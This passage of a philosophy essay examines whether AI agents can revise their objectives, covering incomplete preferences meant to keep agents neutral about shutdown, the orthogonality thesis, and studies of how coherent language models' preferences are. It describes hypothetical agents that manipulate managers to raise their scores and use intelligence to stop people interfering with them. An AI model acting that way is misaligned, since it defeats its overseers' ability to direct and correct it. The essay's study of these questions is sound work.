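An agent that recognizes a hard choice still has to act. It can ask a human, though a self-driving car in traffic often has no time to wait for an answer, or it can pick at random. Wang distinguishes both from *resolving* the choice, which means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and staying at home with his mother. If he thinks about what matters most to him and decides to fight, he changes his priorities and, in Wang's view, partly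 remakes himself. If he decides by tossing a coin, he still prefers neither option.

According to Wang, no known technology lets an agent revise its objectives as people do. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but under higher-level rules that humans wrote for human purposes. He calls this the *Resolution Problem*. The engineer could make the program produce a preference by deleting all but one of its weights, but then she, not the program, would have resolved the choice.

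Wang doesn't say whether anyone should build agents that can resolve hard choices. Such agents might come to pursue goals that conflict with ours. An agent would only need to adjust its objectives within limits, but he thinks those limits could be hard to set. People would also find it harder to understand an agent whose objectives kept changing, and we may think that humans should make some trade-offs themselves, even if machines can make them.

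On the other side, he suggests that picking at random breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and what it does. If we ever want to hold agents accountable for their hard choices, they will have to resolve those choices rather than pick at random. He admits that most philosophers doubt agents can be accountable at all.

The fourth charge would also be more useful against an agent that could revise its objectives, since the rota program can't act on a reason to reject its objective.

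### Gaps left on purpose

Elliott Thornley has proposed giving agents incomplete preferences so that they neither seek nor avoid being shut down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes his proposal and extends it to agents that do many different jobs.

Suppose the rota program becomes a general assistant, and the managers assign it a new job each week. It averages 9 points a week when it orders linen and 6 when it draws up rotas. If its objective is its total score over the year, it gains 3 points for each week it persuades the managers that they need linen rather than a rota. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should rank two futures only if its jobs follow the same schedule in both. It would then do each job as well as it could without preferring any schedule to another.

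The engineer leaves these gaps in the assistant's preferences so that the managers' preferences will decide the matter. The options needn't be hard to compare, since the managers may already know that they need a rota. If the assistant filled a gap by deliberating, like Sartre's student, it would defeat the purpose of the design.

Gustafsson would say that the gaps in the assistant's preferences expose it to a money pump. But the assistant can protect itself as the woman could, by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this supports the view that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. They are less sure how to build incomplete preferences into large systems.

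### Modelling the reasons behind a preference

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. A system that learns only that a nurse prefers one rota to another can't predict what she will want when the ward changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by standards such as fairness or health. Then she weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides.

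They also argue that expected utility theory is incomplete because we can use it to derive a preference for means from a preference for ends, but not to determine which ends to have.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case against representing values as preferences. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. A ranking also can't show that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. When two groups disagree about free speech, a preference model records their opposite rankings but not the arguments each might use to persuade the other.

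They recommend "thick" models of value, which represent how values are justified and how they support one another. Their main example is a method from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Someone who began by quoting the Bible might, on reflection, want the answer to help her consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

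A system that knows why the nurses want rest can notice that a rota with long breaks at the wrong time of night is no use to them. This helps with the second and third charges, because the system can tell more accurately what people meant and what they value. But it doesn't by itself make the system open to reasons. The three-stage model describes how humans decide, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say explicitly that it isn't a design for an AI. An agent could use a detailed model of people's reasons to better predict what they will approve of.

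We could test this by seeing what the agent does when a manager changes his mind for a bad reason. Suppose he valued rest because tired nurses make mistakes, and now wants longer shifts because a rival hospital has them. An agent that only tracks his values will lengthen the shifts. An agent that uses his reasons as a standard could reply that the rival's shifts don't make tired nurses any safer. He could dispute this, and the agent might change the rota if he showed that they do.

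Both groups make proposals of this second kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss formal systems that record which arguments attack which others and work out which sets of arguments are defensible. Edelman and colleagues suggest that one value improves on another if it corrects an error or omission in the other. For example, if honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the listener might explain when each should come first.

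Argument could lead such an agent from its existing commitments to new ones, so it would be open to reasons in roughly the sense Williams described. But the designer would still supply its first commitments and its rules for deciding which arguments succeed. There may also be several equally coherent ways to improve the same set of values, as Hubin objected to Smith.

### Intelligence and goals

In 2012 Nick Bostrom argued that even a highly intelligent agent might not work out for itself that it had a bad objective. His *orthogonality thesis* says that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent rota program could therefore go on maximizing the number of patients each nurse sees, and use its intelligence to stop the nurses from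 interfering.

The Humean view fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis well, because it implies that an agent can reason perfectly and have almost any intrinsic desire. But people who reject the Humean view can accept the thesis too. Parfit thinks that wanting future agony for its own sake is irrational, yet an agent with that desire could still be excellent at planning, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Smith claims that every ideal agent wants to help others and not interfere with them, but his claim allows for very clever agents who fall short of the ideal.

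Bramble's theory is a greater threat to Bostrom's thesis. If every creature with desires wants things to go well, then agents can differ only in their beliefs about what is good, and a more intelligent agent might have truer beliefs. But a designer seems able to build a system that plans effectively to achieve a high patient count without believing that this is good. Bramble would have to say that the system doesn't really want anything, though it would be just as effective.

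Anyone who claims that intelligence would correct a bad goal would have to show that there are reasons against the goal, that intelligence would enable the agent to discover them, and that discovering them would move it to act. A smoker who understands why she should stop but keeps smoking is a problem for the last step. A critic could therefore be right that the rota program has a reason to let the nurses rest and still not know whether it will.

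The thesis is also only about what is possible, not which goals agents will have in practice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that the preferences of language models become more alike as the models become more capable. The models learned from overlapping text, which the researchers think probably explains the similarity, so the finding may not show that intelligent agents discover the same reasons.

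### Do language models have preferences to criticize?

The rota program has a formula that anyone can read. A language model doesn't, so researchers have to infer its preferences from its choices. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and told them to answer only "A" or "B", repeating the questions with the order reversed. Then they fitted a utility function in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

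P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

The utility function fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like Maurice's. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

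This is good evidence that the answers have some order. It is weaker evidence of complete preferences, because the models weren't allowed to say that they couldn't rank two outcomes. Wang objects to behavioural studies generally because they assume that a decision-maker either prefers one option or is indifferent.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, test whether the order holds when the outcomes change slightly. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote six variations on each, making a "ladder" of seven steps from least to most desirable. They kept 100 ladders and compared every step with 30 other statements, asking about each pair 20 times. A model should prefer a higher step to a given statement at least as often as it prefers a lower step to that statement.

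Across 16 model versions, choices followed this rule on all seven steps in only 59.5% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on did best, at 80.1%. Yet when models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one about 97% of the time. They could identify the better step but didn't consistently apply that ranking when comparing the steps with something else.

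Mazeika and colleagues had found that coherence increases with scale. Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern among three sizes of GPT-5.4, where letting the model reason before answering made more difference:

| GPT-5.4 version, smallest first | Coherent without reasoning | Coherent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Their test is strict in that a single small dip counts as a failure, even if the choices otherwise rise steadily, and a rising curve usually fitted the results well. But it is also lenient, because a model passes if it chooses a statement equally often at every step. Opus 4.6 had the top score partly because its curves were notably flat. A flat curve may be appropriate when the other statement is much better or worse than the whole ladder, but it isn't evidence that the model is sensitive to what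 the steps describe.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Outcomes chosen from a varied list will often be far apart, so a model can rank them without forming many cycles. The steps of a ladder are close together, so a less precise ranking will more often put them in the wrong order.

Other studies also give mixed results:

- Mikaelson (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models trade-offs involving matters such as shutdown, deletion and leisure time. Of 48 combinations of a model and a type of trade-off, 5 showed meaningfully coherent preferences and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.
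- *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) looks at what models choose to do, not what they say they prefer. Twenty models from ten providers chose which of two questions to answer or which of two tasks to carry out. They had similar preferences, and more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.
- *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and in long ones.
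- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) finds that models lack stable preferences between sooner and later rewards. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o discounts the future in a regular way, much as people do, but they left models without consistent discount curves out of their main analysis.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) helps to explain why a utility function can fit a language model's choices so well without showing very much. When the model has to answer with a single token, its choice rule has exactly the form of a standard economic model of random utility, so we can always find utilities that fit its answers to one menu of options. It is a harder test to see whether the same utilities fit when the menu changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The study finds that models are coherent about the economic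 content of their choices but don't always ignore irrelevant features of the menu.

Broome's problem also arises for models. If a model chooses differently when the options are reordered, a defender could say that it cares about their order, just as Maurice cared about looking like a coward. Hardly anyone would accept this defence for a model, but consistency alone doesn't rule it out.

So a critic can fault many models for inconsistency, but it is harder to accuse them of pursuing their objectives badly, because those objectives are often unclear. Even a coherent ranking can be terrible. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny valuing people differently by country when asked directly. A critic could then appeal to a principle the model states, as the friend appealed to the woman's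 shame about wanting to be envied. But it is unclear whether the model holds that principle as a value or just gives it as another answer.

### Reasons written into a specification

Developers now publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. Edelman and colleagues criticize such documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec, for relying on text without a fixed structure. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas. The phrase doesn't determine which, and adding "be safe" may create unforeseen conflicts.

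This is a strong objection to short principles, but a weaker one to documents that give reasons for their principles. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives reasons for most of its guidance and expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec also explains many of its rules, but it settles conflicts between instructions largely by rank, putting OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions and developers' above users'.

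An explanation can help a model apply a rule to a new case. If a model knows that a rule about medical advice exists to prevent overdoses, it has a basis for treating a nurse's question about bandages differently. But the model may not be responding to the explanation as a reason, because training on the text could produce the same behaviour in other ways. It would be better evidence if the model stopped applying the rule in a particular case when someone showed that the explanation didn't hold there.

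Anthropic doesn't want this to happen with everything in the document. It asks Claude to keep a few absolute prohibitions however persuasive the argument against them, and not to undermine human oversight even if its other values seem to favour doing so. Anthropic gives the reason that training may have given the model bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing. These commitments resemble Bratman's policies about which desires to count. A person can have a good reason to give no weight to some of her own reasoning, for example if she knows that she always finds excuses to drink.

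### Designers and parents

A designed agent's values may be its own even though somebody else put them there. A woman's concern for people in pain may come from the years she spent looking after a sick parent, and her parents may also have deliberately taught her to be kind. We don't usually think either makes her concern any less her own.

Most of the views discussed so far treat a value's origin as unimportant in itself. A Humean asks what the agent wants now or would want after deliberating, while Parfit asks whether the thing is worth wanting. Wang sees a difference in authority between designed systems and people, since even self-modifying systems change under rules that serve their designers' purposes, whereas people usually don't revise their aims to serve a higher being. But that difference concerns who controls the agent now, and strict parents or a cult can also have considerable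 control over a person.

The amount of control still matters. A designer can often rewrite an agent's goals after training. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias. A designer can also train the agent to approve of the goals she gives it. Anthropic says that, for this reason, it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the constitution as strong evidence that the constitution is right. Parents also influence what their children will approve of, but much less precisely.

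A child also has motives and experiences that her parents didn't choose. She gets hungry, makes friends they dislike and reads books they have never heard of, and she can use what she learns to question what they taught her. The rota program can't do this, because everything it could use to judge its objective is already in the objective. A language model is somewhere in between. It learns from an enormous amount of human writing before its developers train it to follow their specification, and researchers find some preferences in it that nobody intended.

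The engineer can tell the program that it has misunderstood her, just as a mother can tell her daughter, "That isn't what I meant to teach you." But the daughter may reply that she has thought about it and disagrees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold an AI assistant to the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should agree on. Those standards give the engineer and the nurses a clear basis for complaint. But an agent might be able to ask why it should be a good assistant, just as the woman asked why she should be a good agent.
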